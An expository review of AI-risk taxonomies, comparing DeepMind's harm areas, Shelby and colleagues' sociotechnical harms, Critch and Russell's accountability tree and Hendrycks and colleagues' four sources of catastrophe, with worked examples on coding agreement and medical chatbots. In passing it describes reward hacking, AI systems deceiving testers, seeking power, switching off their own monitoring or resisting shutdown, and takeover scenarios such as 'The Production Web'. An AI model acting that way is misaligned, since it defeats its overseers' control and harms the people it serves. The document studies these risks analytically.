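# Taxonomies of Risks from Advanced AI: How the Categories Are Drawn and Where They Disagree

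## What a risk taxonomy is and how one is judged

A taxonomy of AI risks is a set of named categories for the ways artificial intelligence could do damage, with rules for what goes in each. Some have three categories and others have dozens. Researchers use them to organise a scattered literature, companies use them to decide which dangers to test for, and governments use them to decide which uses of AI carry legal duties. No taxonomy has become standard. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) found 74 documents that classify AI risks across industries, all but five dated after 2020.

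The 2025 edition of Slattery and colleagues' review covered 65 of these documents, of which 35 came from universities, 15 from industry, and 15 from governments, international bodies and non-governmental organisations. The intended readers are other academics, engineers who need a checklist before a product launch, auditors, and officials drafting rules.

### Hazard, risk and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which people often use interchangeably in everyday English. Harm is the injury or damage itself. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers justify the claim that a system is safe, takes the latter two definitions from safety engineering. The machinery-safety standard ISO 12100 adds a step between hazard and harm, called the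 hazardous situation, in which a person comes within reach of the hazard. A hot stove in an empty kitchen is a hazard, but it can't burn anyone until someone comes near it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies this sequence to robots that take their instructions from a language model.

If a pharmacy's chatbot sometimes states the wrong dose of a medicine, that tendency is the hazard. A parent who asks it how much fever syrup to give a small child, with no other advice available, is in a hazardous situation. If the child takes too much and falls ill, that illness is the harm. The risk is an estimate of how likely such harm is and how severe it would be. If the chatbot gets one dose in a thousand wrong, answers 100,000 such questions a month, and one parent in fifty follows a wrong answer without checking the label, the pharmacy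 should expect two wrong doses a month and has to judge how bad they would be. Retraining the model would reduce the hazard. Printing the dose in large type on the bottle would lower the risk without changing the hazard.

Published lists often mix the three. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) points to a Microsoft taxonomy that counts "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. It also cites a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that lists security breaches beside monetary loss as a type of harm, and a Google DeepMind paper that uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. These few hand-picked examples show that the mixing happens, but not how common it is. *Risks vs. Harms* is also loose in its own definition of risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which leaves out probability, even though a risk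 may never materialize.

Slattery and colleagues report that only eight of the 65 documents in the 2025 review defined risk. Six of the eight combined probability or likelihood with the size of the consequences. The seventh, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, multiplied hazard by exposure and vulnerability. In the chatbot example, exposure would be how many parents consult the chatbot, and vulnerability would be how easily a small child comes to harm. The eighth, "the impact of uncertainty on objectives", is broad enough to include a company's weak quarterly sales. Many writers seem to assume that the word needs no explanation. *AI Risk*, a review of how scholars understand the term, excluded texts that list prominent AI risks without discussing what makes something a risk.

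Some taxonomists do keep the parts separate. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists 13 kinds of large-scale risk and, separately, 50 sources that contribute to them. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) treat the leaking of personal data as one risk with several mechanisms. A model may repeat details that a user typed in or reproduce details memorised from its training data. They grade memorisation more strictly because the people in the training data do not know they are exposed. The worst score starts at a leak rate of 30% for memorised details and 60% for details typed in by users. An auditor whose list had a single entry for "data leaks" could not record that difference.

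Names can also cause confusion. Psychologists use the term "jingle-jangle fallacies" for cases where people use one name for different things, or different names for the same thing. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one taxonomy means that a model might leak sensitive information from its training data, and in another means freedom from government surveillance. Filtering training data can help with the leak, but it can't stop a police force from buying face-recognition software. Their own taxonomy puts the leak under "Privacy and security" and the surveillance under "Malicious actors and misuse".

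The opposite problem arises with AI systems that exploit a badly chosen target, such as a cleaning robot that covers its own camera because it earns points for seeing no dirt. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls this "reward hacking", meaning that a system learns an unwanted strategy because the strategy scores well on the measure used in training. The well-known list *Specification gaming examples in AI* calls it "specification gaming", a term that usually covers any stated objective and not just a training score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses "goal misspecification", which it classes as a hazard, for the flaw in the target rather than the behaviour that exploits it. Anyone merging the three vocabularies has to decide whether to treat these terms as one entry or several.

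### What the categories sort by

An axis is a property that a taxonomy uses to sort risks. Six axes recur, and the pharmacy chatbot can be placed on each.

| Axis | Question | The wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Who or what brings the harm about, and on purpose or not? | An error by the chatbot that nobody intended |
| Type of harm | What does the damage consist of? | Physical injury |
| Timing | At what stage of the system's life does the risk arise? | After release |
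| Severity | How bad could it get? | Grave for one family, far from a catastrophe |
| Who is harmed | Who bears the damage? | A child who never used the chatbot |
| Who must act | Who can prevent it, or has a duty to? | The developer, the pharmacy, perhaps a medicines regulator |

("Timing" has other meanings too, such as how soon a danger will arrive.)

Most schemes use more than one axis. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The framework separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that reasonably could happen. It also links each harm to whoever suffered it.

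The axis a scheme follows is not always obvious. IBM's AI Risk Atlas has five headings: training data, inference (running a trained model), output, non-technical, and agentic (for systems that act with some independence). Golpayegani and colleagues read these as sorting risks by where they originate, while Galdon Clavell and colleagues read them as sorting by lifecycle stage. The first three headings fit either reading, but "agentic" describes a kind of system and "non-technical" covers whatever remains.

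Unlike the other axes, severity needs a threshold before it can sort risks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reserves "critical" for cases such as discriminatory harm that may injure several people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes one definition of catastrophic harm that starts at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". An event could therefore receive the highest rating on the first scale and still fall below the threshold of the second.

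Taxonomies differ most in whether they sort risks by cause or by type of harm. Causal categories tend to be broad. "Unintended error by an AI system after release" covers a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a drug, a loan application refused by mistake and a self-driving car that fails to see a cyclist, so it is of little use to a doctor, a banking supervisor or a traffic engineer. Harm categories are narrower but don't identify the cause. "Physical injury" covers both the chatbot's mistake and a poisoner who asks the same chatbot for a fatal dose. Each cause can lead to many harms and each harm can have many causes, so neither list fits inside the other. Slattery and colleagues found this when they tried to merge the published schemes, and they built two taxonomies instead of one.

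### The usual tests

The tests that reviewers of AI taxonomies cite come from the study of information systems. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values. The values within a dimension must be mutually exclusive, so that no object has two of them, and collectively exhaustive, so that every object has one. Each possible combination of values across the dimensions is a box, and the number of boxes is the number of values in each dimension multiplied together. For example, the two dimensions of cause (person or AI system) and intent (deliberate or accidental) give four boxes.

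Some AI risks don't fit a scheme that attributes each risk to either a person or an AI. If a parent words a question ambiguously and the chatbot guesses wrong, both contribute to the error. Adding a third value, "both or unclear", gives every case a place, but the cases grouped under it may have little in common. In the causal scheme of Slattery and colleagues, 21% of the coded risks fall into such an "Other" category for who or what causes the risk.

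Beyond the formal definition, Nickerson and colleagues ask for five qualities. A taxonomy should be concise, with few enough categories to hold in mind, and robust, with enough categories to tell different objects apart, though these two goals are in tension. It should also be comprehensive, extendible when new kinds of object appear, and explanatory, so that readers learn something useful about an object from its place in the taxonomy. Nickerson and colleagues call these conditions necessary but not sufficient. The only sufficient condition they could offer was that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular.

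Slattery and colleagues observe, without scoring the taxonomies, that AI risk taxonomies generally do poorly by these standards. Many cover a great deal but have overlapping categories, others stay short by omitting risks, few explain how they will be revised, and most describe risks without explaining them. Documentation is often weak too, both in AI and in other fields. In the 2025 review, 25 of the 65 documents gave no detailed account of their method, and Nickerson and colleagues found no stated method in 30 of the 73 taxonomy papers they surveyed from computing and business.

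How much a failed test matters depends on what the list is for. Nickerson and colleagues aim for useful taxonomies, not "correct" ones, and tell the builder to start from the taxonomy's purpose and users. For example, computers can reasonably be sorted by processing power or by how people use them, and the resulting categories will differ.

A list in a statute is meant to settle who owes a duty, so a company needs to be able to tell whether its product is on the list. The list does not have to cover every danger, because a legislature may leave some dangers to other laws or decide not to regulate them. An omission is a fair criticism only if the drafters meant to include what is missing. Overlap is mostly harmless, since a hiring tool that fits two entries is still on the list, and it causes problems only if the two entries carry different duties. Extendibility causes more problems in law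 than in science. The EU's AI Act allows amendments to its list of high-risk uses without a whole new law, and Golpayegani and colleagues point out that this leaves companies unsure what they will have to document.

Auditors need a taxonomy that links named risks to tests. The Eticas taxonomy is designed to do this, though with 70 subcategories it is not concise. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give a worked example using published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model leaked email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials after seeing no, one and three examples of a model doing so, and they convert these results into a grade of E, the lowest. They criticize nearly all other taxonomies for stopping at naming risks. Eticas is an auditing company and has a commercial interest in this criticism, but a reader can follow this one example from the test to the grade.

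### Coding and agreement

Coding means assigning each risk or incident to categories by written rules. Single-label coding allows one category per item. For example, AI-generated disinformation fits both "Misinformation" and "Malicious actors and misuse" in the scheme of Slattery and colleagues, whose rule was to choose the most relevant category. Multi-label coding lets an item keep every label that applies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses multi-label data from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that monitors media reports of AI incidents, and reports percentages of all harm labels, not of incidents.

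A category's share depends on whether coders can give an incident more than one label. In a set of 100 incidents, 40 might involve only a loss of privacy, 40 only a loss of money, and 20 both. Under single-label coding, privacy's share can be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how coders classify the 20 incidents that involve both. Under multi-label coding, there are 120 labels, and privacy makes up 50% of the labels but applies to 60% of the incidents.

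Whatever the rule, two people applying it separately should get roughly the same result. The raw percentage of matching answers flatters them, because some matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into misuse and malfunction. Both choose malfunction for 70 and misuse for 10, and they disagree on the other 20, ten in each direction. They match on 80% of incidents. But each coder chose malfunction 80 times, and two people answering at random in those proportions would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If they had agreed on 40 incidents of each kind, with the same 20 disagreements,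 chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. A high kappa shows that coders apply the categories consistently, but the categories may still be useless.

Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort risks into their categories the same way, and only one reviewer coded each risk. They report that two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records (91%) in a trial run, but those reviewers were deciding which papers to include in the review. The 91% is also not corrected for agreement by chance. If each reviewer had accepted only one paper, and each had chosen a different one, they would still have agreed on 91% of the records, but kappa, which corrects for chance, would be slightly below zero.

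## DeepMind's taxonomy of language-model risks, sorted by type of harm

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one of the most cited classifications of AI risk about a year before ChatGPT appeared. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks of language models, which are systems trained to predict text, and sorted them into six areas. A shorter conference paper, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), kept the areas and renamed two of them. The table uses the 2022 names and adds the mechanism for each area from the 2021 paper.

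| Area | Two of its risks | How the harm arises |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Social stereotypes; worse performance in some languages | The model reproduces patterns in its training text |
| Information hazards | Leaking private data; correctly inferring private traits | The training text contains the information, or the model can infer it |
| Misinformation harms | Misleading statements; bad medical or legal advice | The model assigns high probability to false or poor text |
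| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation; code for cyberattacks | A person sets out to do damage |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance on human-like chatbots; assistants that present as female | The system engages its user in conversation |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Energy use; damage to creative professions | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others |

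DeepMind researchers from several disciplines held workshops to collect known risks and foresee new ones. They filled the gaps by searching policy papers, news reports and academic literature in fields from gender studies to software safety. They then grouped the risks by theme, so the areas rest on the judgement of one company's staff. They left out harms from training the models, such as the working conditions of the people who label data. They also left out risks that depended on images, on a specific application such as a therapy chatbot, or on abilities still several years away.

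In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues called a risk "observed" if they had evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if they had none yet but thought it likely enough to deserve attention. They classed leaks of private data as observed because OpenAI's GPT-2 had repeated phone numbers and email addresses from its training text. They classed fraud, cyberattack code and mass surveillance as anticipated. They discussed the mechanism, evidence and remedies for observed risks in full, and described anticipated risks more briefly.

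Much of the evidence for observed risks came from tests rather than from cases of actual harm. As an example of bad advice in sensitive fields, the 2022 paper cites a chatbot built on GPT-3, a later OpenAI model. When medical practitioners asked it whether an invented patient should kill themselves, it answered "I think you should".

The six areas are not all defined by the same criterion. "Malicious uses" is defined by intent, and "human-computer interaction harms" by the kind of product. If a chatbot answers an innocent question with an invented claim that a vaccine is dangerous, the claim counts as misinformation. If a campaigner asks for the same claim in order to spread it, it counts as malicious use, although the harm to a reader who believes it and skips the vaccine is the same. Stereotypes are also split between two areas. Those in generated text fall under discrimination, while those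 that a company conveys by giving its assistant a woman's name fall under human-computer interaction.

### The 2023 revision

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) extended the list from text to images, audio and video. It kept six areas and a detailed table of 21 entries, but changed their contents. "Human autonomy and integrity harms" replaced human-computer interaction, and covers manipulation and overreliance as well as deepfakes of people and the use of artists' work without their consent. The socioeconomic area now included exploitation of the workers who label training data, which the earlier versions had excluded.

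The 2022 paper listed scams and the manipulation of users as anticipated risks. A year later, Weidinger and colleagues could cite news reports of both, in which criminals imitated a trusted person's voice to obtain bank details and a chatbot persuaded someone to harm themselves. They still marked their example of cyberattack code as hypothetical.

They presented the list as a synthesis of earlier taxonomies and not as new research. They needed it in order to find out which risks anyone could already test for, and for that purpose they added a second way of sorting, by where an evaluator looks for the harm. There are three layers:

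- **Capability:** what the model does when tested alone, for example how often it states falsehoods.
- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use it, for example whether they believe the falsehoods.
- **Systemic impact:** what widespread use does to society, the economy or the natural environment, for example whether people lose trust in the news.

The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers in older industries tested each component separately and treated the combined results as a safety assessment, but this works badly where people and software interact in many unplanned ways. An evaluator can work on all three layers at once.

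Weidinger and colleagues then collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most tested only capability, and three quarters dealt only with text. Four covered audio and none covered video. Even representation harms, the best-covered area, had gaps. Of the 83 evaluations in that area, 60 covered only text, and those on discrimination rarely covered traits other than gender and skin colour, such as age, religion or disability.

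### False medical advice at each layer

At the capability layer, a tester asks the model questions and grades the answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team asked four chatbots 222 questions and rated between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers unsafe.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested two layers with the same ten medical scenarios. Given the full scenario, three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers also randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of these models or, as a control group, to do whatever they would normally do at home, which for most meant searching the internet or relying on what they knew. People using a model named a relevant condition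 in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right next step, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

An evaluator who stopped at the first layer would have expected these models to help patients, but information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often failed to include it in their final answer. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain and got opposite advice, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

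Other tests without human users also failed to predict the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the scores rose and correlated only weakly with those of real people.

"Misinformation" is a poor label for many of these failures, because the model made a correct suggestion that the user did not use. The remedy also differs, since making the model more accurate does little for a patient who forgets to mention a symptom, but a chatbot that asks follow-up questions might help.

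The three models are old by late-2026 standards, but there is evidence of problems in newer products. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients on how urgently they need care, cites a study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. The service underrated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overrated that of 64.8% of cases suited to home care. The test format may explain part of such a result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five newer models averaged 63.6% under a constrained format and 70.1% in a more natural exchange. The constrained prompts told the model to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first. Both results concern written cases, so they don't show what real patients would have done with the advice.

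The systemic layer concerns the effects on a health service when very many people consult a chatbot first. *CARE-Bench* also cites a survey by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. A chatbot that overrates urgency may waste only an afternoon of each user's time, but it could fill emergency departments. To detect such effects, an evaluator would have to track admissions and late diagnoses across a population, which none of these studies did.

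### Sorting by what is done to people

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, began with the people affected and not with the model. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on algorithms of many kinds, from advertising software to speech recognition, and grouped the harms described there under five headings:

- **Representational harms** demean, stereotype or erase a social group, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women.
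- **Allocative harms** deprive people of money or opportunities, such as a mortgage or a job.
- **Quality-of-service harms** arise when a system works worse for some groups. One study of speech recognition found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.
- **Interpersonal harms** include loss of privacy, control or health, and abuse by other people, such as a former partner who tampers with a woman's car through its app.
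- **Social-system harms** affect whole societies, through damage to public knowledge, politics, culture, the economy or the environment.

DeepMind's scheme classifies the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose of fever syrup as misinformation. Shelby and colleagues would classify it as an interpersonal harm, because they put "diminished health and well-being" under that heading and count incorrect health inferences among its sources. The label is odd for an injury involving a child and a machine. If someone had deliberately used the chatbot to produce the false dose and mislead the parent, DeepMind's category would change to malicious use, but the harm would still be interpersonal because the child's injury would be the same. If the chatbot made more mistakes in Javanese than in English, the disparity would be a quality-of-service harm under Shelby and colleagues' headings and would fall in DeepMind's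 discrimination area.

In both schemes, some harms fit more than one category. DeepMind's researchers put artists' lost income under socioeconomic harms. Shelby and colleagues quote that passage as an example of allocative harm, but elsewhere list damage to creative economies from image generators as a social-system harm. They acknowledge this overlap and advise users to consider several headings at once. Their last two headings are also very broad, and by their own counts cover 134 of the roughly 169 themes they found in the literature.

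Which scheme to choose depends on who is using it. A team that trains a language model can use DeepMind's risk areas to look for the weakness in the model that leads to each harm. Shelby and colleagues point out that such lists are less useful to people who build a search engine or a social network, where several models run together and the harm depends partly on the setting.

### Cause, control and later use

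DeepMind's list shows who could be hurt and how but, like other lists sorted by type of harm, is little help in identifying causes. The 2021 report does discuss where risks originate, tracing privacy leaks to private data in the training text and suggesting better filtering. But the list isn't sorted by origin, so someone looking for every risk that better training data could reduce has to search all six areas.

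The early versions also had no area for AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Weidinger and colleagues treated the subject as out of scope and referred readers to other work on superintelligence. The 2022 paper does touch on the problem when it discusses the manipulation of chatbot users, citing an experiment in which two programs negotiated in ordinary language and learned to deceive without being designed to. The 2023 definition of autonomy harms goes further and mentions "circumventing meaningful human control", but none of the four risks listed under it involves a system that evades its developers. An auditor who used the list unchanged in 2026 would have no obvious place to record an AI system that switched off its own monitoring.

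Another objection is that the categories are too coarse for judging a particular product. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) raises it against both DeepMind's taxonomy and that of Shelby and colleagues, though it praises them as overviews of the field. For example, a model that invents facts may be harmless when a novelist asks for a plot but dangerous when a voter asks about an election. The three layers that DeepMind's researchers published some months later partly address this objection by taking the user and the setting into account, but the categories stayed just as broad.

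Other researchers have mostly reused parts of the taxonomy. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a set of prompts for testing the safeguards of language models, kept five of the six areas and dropped the one on automation, access and the environment. A single reply cannot show that a model has put someone out of work or used too much electricity, so such harms are easily left out of tests built on prompts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label training data, adopted the three layers. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used DeepMind's categories to label developers' documentation and reported incidents.

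By then the original list was also becoming a historical reference. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2022 paper as an early comprehensive taxonomy but uses IBM's AI Risk Atlas for its experiments. Slattery and colleagues used the six areas as the starting point for their larger domain taxonomy. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents drawn from news reports, labels its cases with that taxonomy's categories.

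## Two classifications of AI catastrophe from 2023, sorted by cause

In June 2023, two papers classified the largest dangers from AI by cause. Both covered AI systems that act against the interests of the people who built them, a subject that DeepMind's researchers had left out. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), short for "Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", sorted the dangers by who is accountable for them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted them by their source.

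Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell are computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues wrote for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A few weeks earlier, the Center had published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading scientists and AI executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many readers wanted to know how AI could cause extinction, and both papers were partly an answer.

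Neither group set a numerical threshold for the harms it classified. Hendrycks and colleagues use "catastrophe" for events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and they call a catastrophe existential if humanity could not recover from it. Critch and Russell's term "societal-scale" harm has a lower bar, because it includes harm to individuals once enough of them suffer it. One of their examples is a chatbot whose advice leads too many young people to quit their jobs.

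### A decision tree about accountability

Critch and Russell thought earlier research had focused too much on a single advanced system with the wrong goals. Harm can also come from many systems interacting, or from people who misuse a system that works as its developers intended. Their decision tree starts with a harm to society in which AI played a part. Five yes-or-no questions about the AI's creators are then used to sort the harm into one of six types.

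| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | Next question |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | Next question |
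| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference | Next question |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization | State weaponization |

The chatbot that makes people quit their jobs is an example of an impact bigger than expected. Its makers test it for six months on people who want to talk about stress, but not on groups of friends, and almost nobody regrets using it. After its release, it spreads to more than half of people in their twenties. It often advises them to "get some distance from their stressors", and many act on this advice together because whole groups of friends hear it.

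In the next type, the creators do expect a large impact but think it will be good. For example, a technology company gives a billion people an email assistant that suggests replies and privately explains why. Users accept more suggestions when the explanation makes them nervous, so the assistant learns to warn them that their friends might take offence. After some years, many people have become anxious and distrustful.

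Wilful indifference is similar except that the creators know about the danger. In Critch and Russell's example, a company uses software that automatically tests changes to the company's product and keeps those that attract users. The software learns to make users cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company is making money, and an outside auditor can't understand the software well enough to find fault.

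Critch and Russell think readers can easily imagine the two kinds of weaponization, so they give no stories for them. A criminal might load a delivery drone with explosives, and a state might use armed drones for mass killing.

Diffusion of responsibility is the most unusual type. Slattery and colleagues found risks from several interacting AI systems in relatively few of the frameworks they reviewed. Critch and Russell's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Their main fictional example is the story "The Production Web".

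In the story, competing companies build management software based on a newly published algorithm. Managers find that the software can do almost their whole job. Within a few years, software and robots can do nearly any work faster and more cheaply than people, and companies that keep human staff go out of business. Life improves at first, because goods are cheap and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Meanwhile, automated companies in mining, construction, freight, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until together they need nothing from anyone else.

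Auditors can't follow what these companies are doing, and even the boards can't tell whether the companies still serve human needs. By the time people are sure that they don't, everyone depends on the companies' factories, which are too well protected to shut down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. At best, humanity stops them and endures decades of hardship, possibly including famine. At worst, it ends up at war with the companies or dies out before it can organise a defence.

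No company in the story wants this outcome, and no single program has an obvious fault. The software copies the goals of human business leaders, such as profit and market share, and competition between companies then leads to the outcome. Critch and Russell compare the result to the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. Fixing one company's software would not help, so they propose institutions that monitor how algorithms behave across the world economy, and regulation of algorithms similar to that of food and medicines.

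Their other remedies also depend on the type. For creators who underestimate their impact, they suggest systems that act more cautiously the more copies are running. A bot that sends one person to Central Park for lunch does no harm, but a million copies giving the same advice would fill the park. For indifferent creators, they recommend outside audits and systems that an auditor can understand. Against criminals, they suggest scrambling a program's code so that nobody can remove its safety check, although the available methods were too slow for practical use. For states, they suggest AI mediators that might help negotiate treaties, and technical ways for rivals to share control of powerful AI systems, though they admit using AI to prevent wars may be unlikely to work.

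### What an exhaustive tree guarantees

Each question in the tree divides the remaining cases into "yes" and "no", so every case falls under exactly one of the six types. Safety engineers use the same logic in fault trees, which start from a failure and branch into the conditions that could produce it. In a forum post announcing *TASRA*, Critch (2023) hoped that the paper would persuade more people to look for risks with exhaustive arguments of this kind.

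An exhaustive taxonomy is easy to construct. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would cover every disaster but would not be useful. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests remedies.

People can also miss scenarios even when the set of categories is complete. Someone could know that products sometimes turn out worse than expected and still never think of an email assistant that makes people distrust their friends. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which lists Critch and Russell's taxonomy among those that AI developers could build on, warns that taxonomies of catastrophic risk will most likely miss some risks.

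The guarantee also holds only if each question has a clear answer. Two careful people could disagree about whether a risk was "substantial" or an impact "major", and so assign the same case to different types. Critch and Russell did not test how often independent coders would agree.

Finally, the tree is short because it discards information. Five yes-or-no questions would allow 32 combinations of answers, but most of the tree's paths end early. If anonymous volunteers with no organisation or leader built an AI to sabotage power stations, the tree would stop at the question about a unified group. It would put the case in the same category as the flash crash, diffusion of responsibility, although the volunteers meant to do harm and the trading companies did not. Critch and Russell describe this category as a hedge against gaps in the other five, so it was bound to contain a mixture.

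They built the tree partly to fill a gap in an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who sorted dangers by whether they arise on purpose, by mistake or from a system's environment, and whether before or after deployment. They found the scheme useful but not exhaustive, because Yampolskiy assumed that a system's creators share one intention. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same scheme as the basis for their categories.

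### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for a general audience and aimed to describe the main sources of catastrophic risk, not every possible one. Each of their four sources has a different kind of cause. Malicious use is intentional, the AI race is environmental or structural, organizational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs have an internal cause because the danger comes from the system itself. The first three resemble a common division of AI risks into misuse, structure and accident.

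Malicious use covers terrorists who want a biological weapon, propagandists, and governments or companies that use AI to make their power permanent. One piece of evidence is a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxic molecules instead of penalizing them. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidates for chemical weapons.

In an AI race, competition pushes companies and countries to take risks that they would all prefer to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who believe that giving AI more control carries a 10% chance of human extinction, while holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. The leaders may choose to risk extinction. The category also includes a slower process resembling natural selection, in which developers copy the systems that do best in the market. If these systems are also the hardest to switch off,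 that trait will spread even though nobody chose it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that failing to stop such races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

Organizational risks are accidents in complicated systems, often in organizations with poor safety habits. To show that these accidents can happen without a race, the paper cites the explosion of the Challenger space shuttle in 1986, when the space race had largely faded, and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of the same year. In a less serious example from AI, researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model while cleaning up code, and overnight the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text.

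Rogue AIs pursue goals that conflict with human interests. A system might exploit a flawed measure of success, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "proxy gaming" and others call reward hacking. Its goals might drift as it adapts to new surroundings. It might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, or deceive the people who test it. Unlike an oil spill, a rogue AI could also resist the people trying to contain it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider rogue AI the only source of risk that is unique to AI, and they admit that parts of their account are speculative.

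The sources can also act together. In one of the paper's examples, a company under pressure from rivals saves money on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone uses the model to do harm. In another, a rushed company mistakes gains in general ability for gains in safety and releases a powerful system that it can't control. An arms race could make such a loss of control deadlier, because the system might have weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that broader social measures are needed in addition to research on controlling AI.

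Hendrycks and colleagues describe the four sources as "proximate" causes, meaning those closest to the harm, but in these examples the race is the most distant cause. Someone who classified each catastrophe by its first cause would put many of them under the AI race, while someone who classified by the last step would choose malicious use or rogue AIs. They give no rule for choosing between the two approaches.

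Two of the paper's stories show the problem. In one, a startup's biology model leaks onto the internet and extremists use it to create a deadly virus. In the other, a company overrules its chief risk officer and releases a model that terrorists use to steal nuclear and biological secrets. In both, a company fails to protect its model and a group exploits the failure, but the paper uses the first story as an example of malicious use and the second as an example of organizational risks.

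### Three cases under both schemes

The table sorts three hypothetical cases under each scheme.

| Case | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use a company's AI model to engineer a pandemic | Malicious use | Criminal weaponization according to the text; worse than expected or wilful indifference according to the tree |
| A company rushes out a faulty system for running power grids, which blacks out several countries | AI race or organizational risks | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference if the company foresaw a substantial risk |
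| An AI system hides its aims, gains power and resists being shut down | Rogue AIs | Any of the six types, depending on its creators |

The pandemic is the easiest case to classify under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme because the terrorists intended the harm. Critch and Russell's questions, however, concern the AI's creators. The terrorists did not create the model, and the company that did had no wish to hurt anyone, so the case fits neither kind of weaponization. It counts as wilful indifference if the company expected a substantial risk, and as worse than expected if the company foresaw a large impact but no such risk.

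Yet Critch and Russell's description of criminal weaponization covers technology that "falls into the hands of people looking to cause trouble", as with the delivery drone. One could reconcile the description with the tree by treating anyone who modifies a system as its creator, but that would not work if the terrorists asked an unmodified chatbot for instructions.

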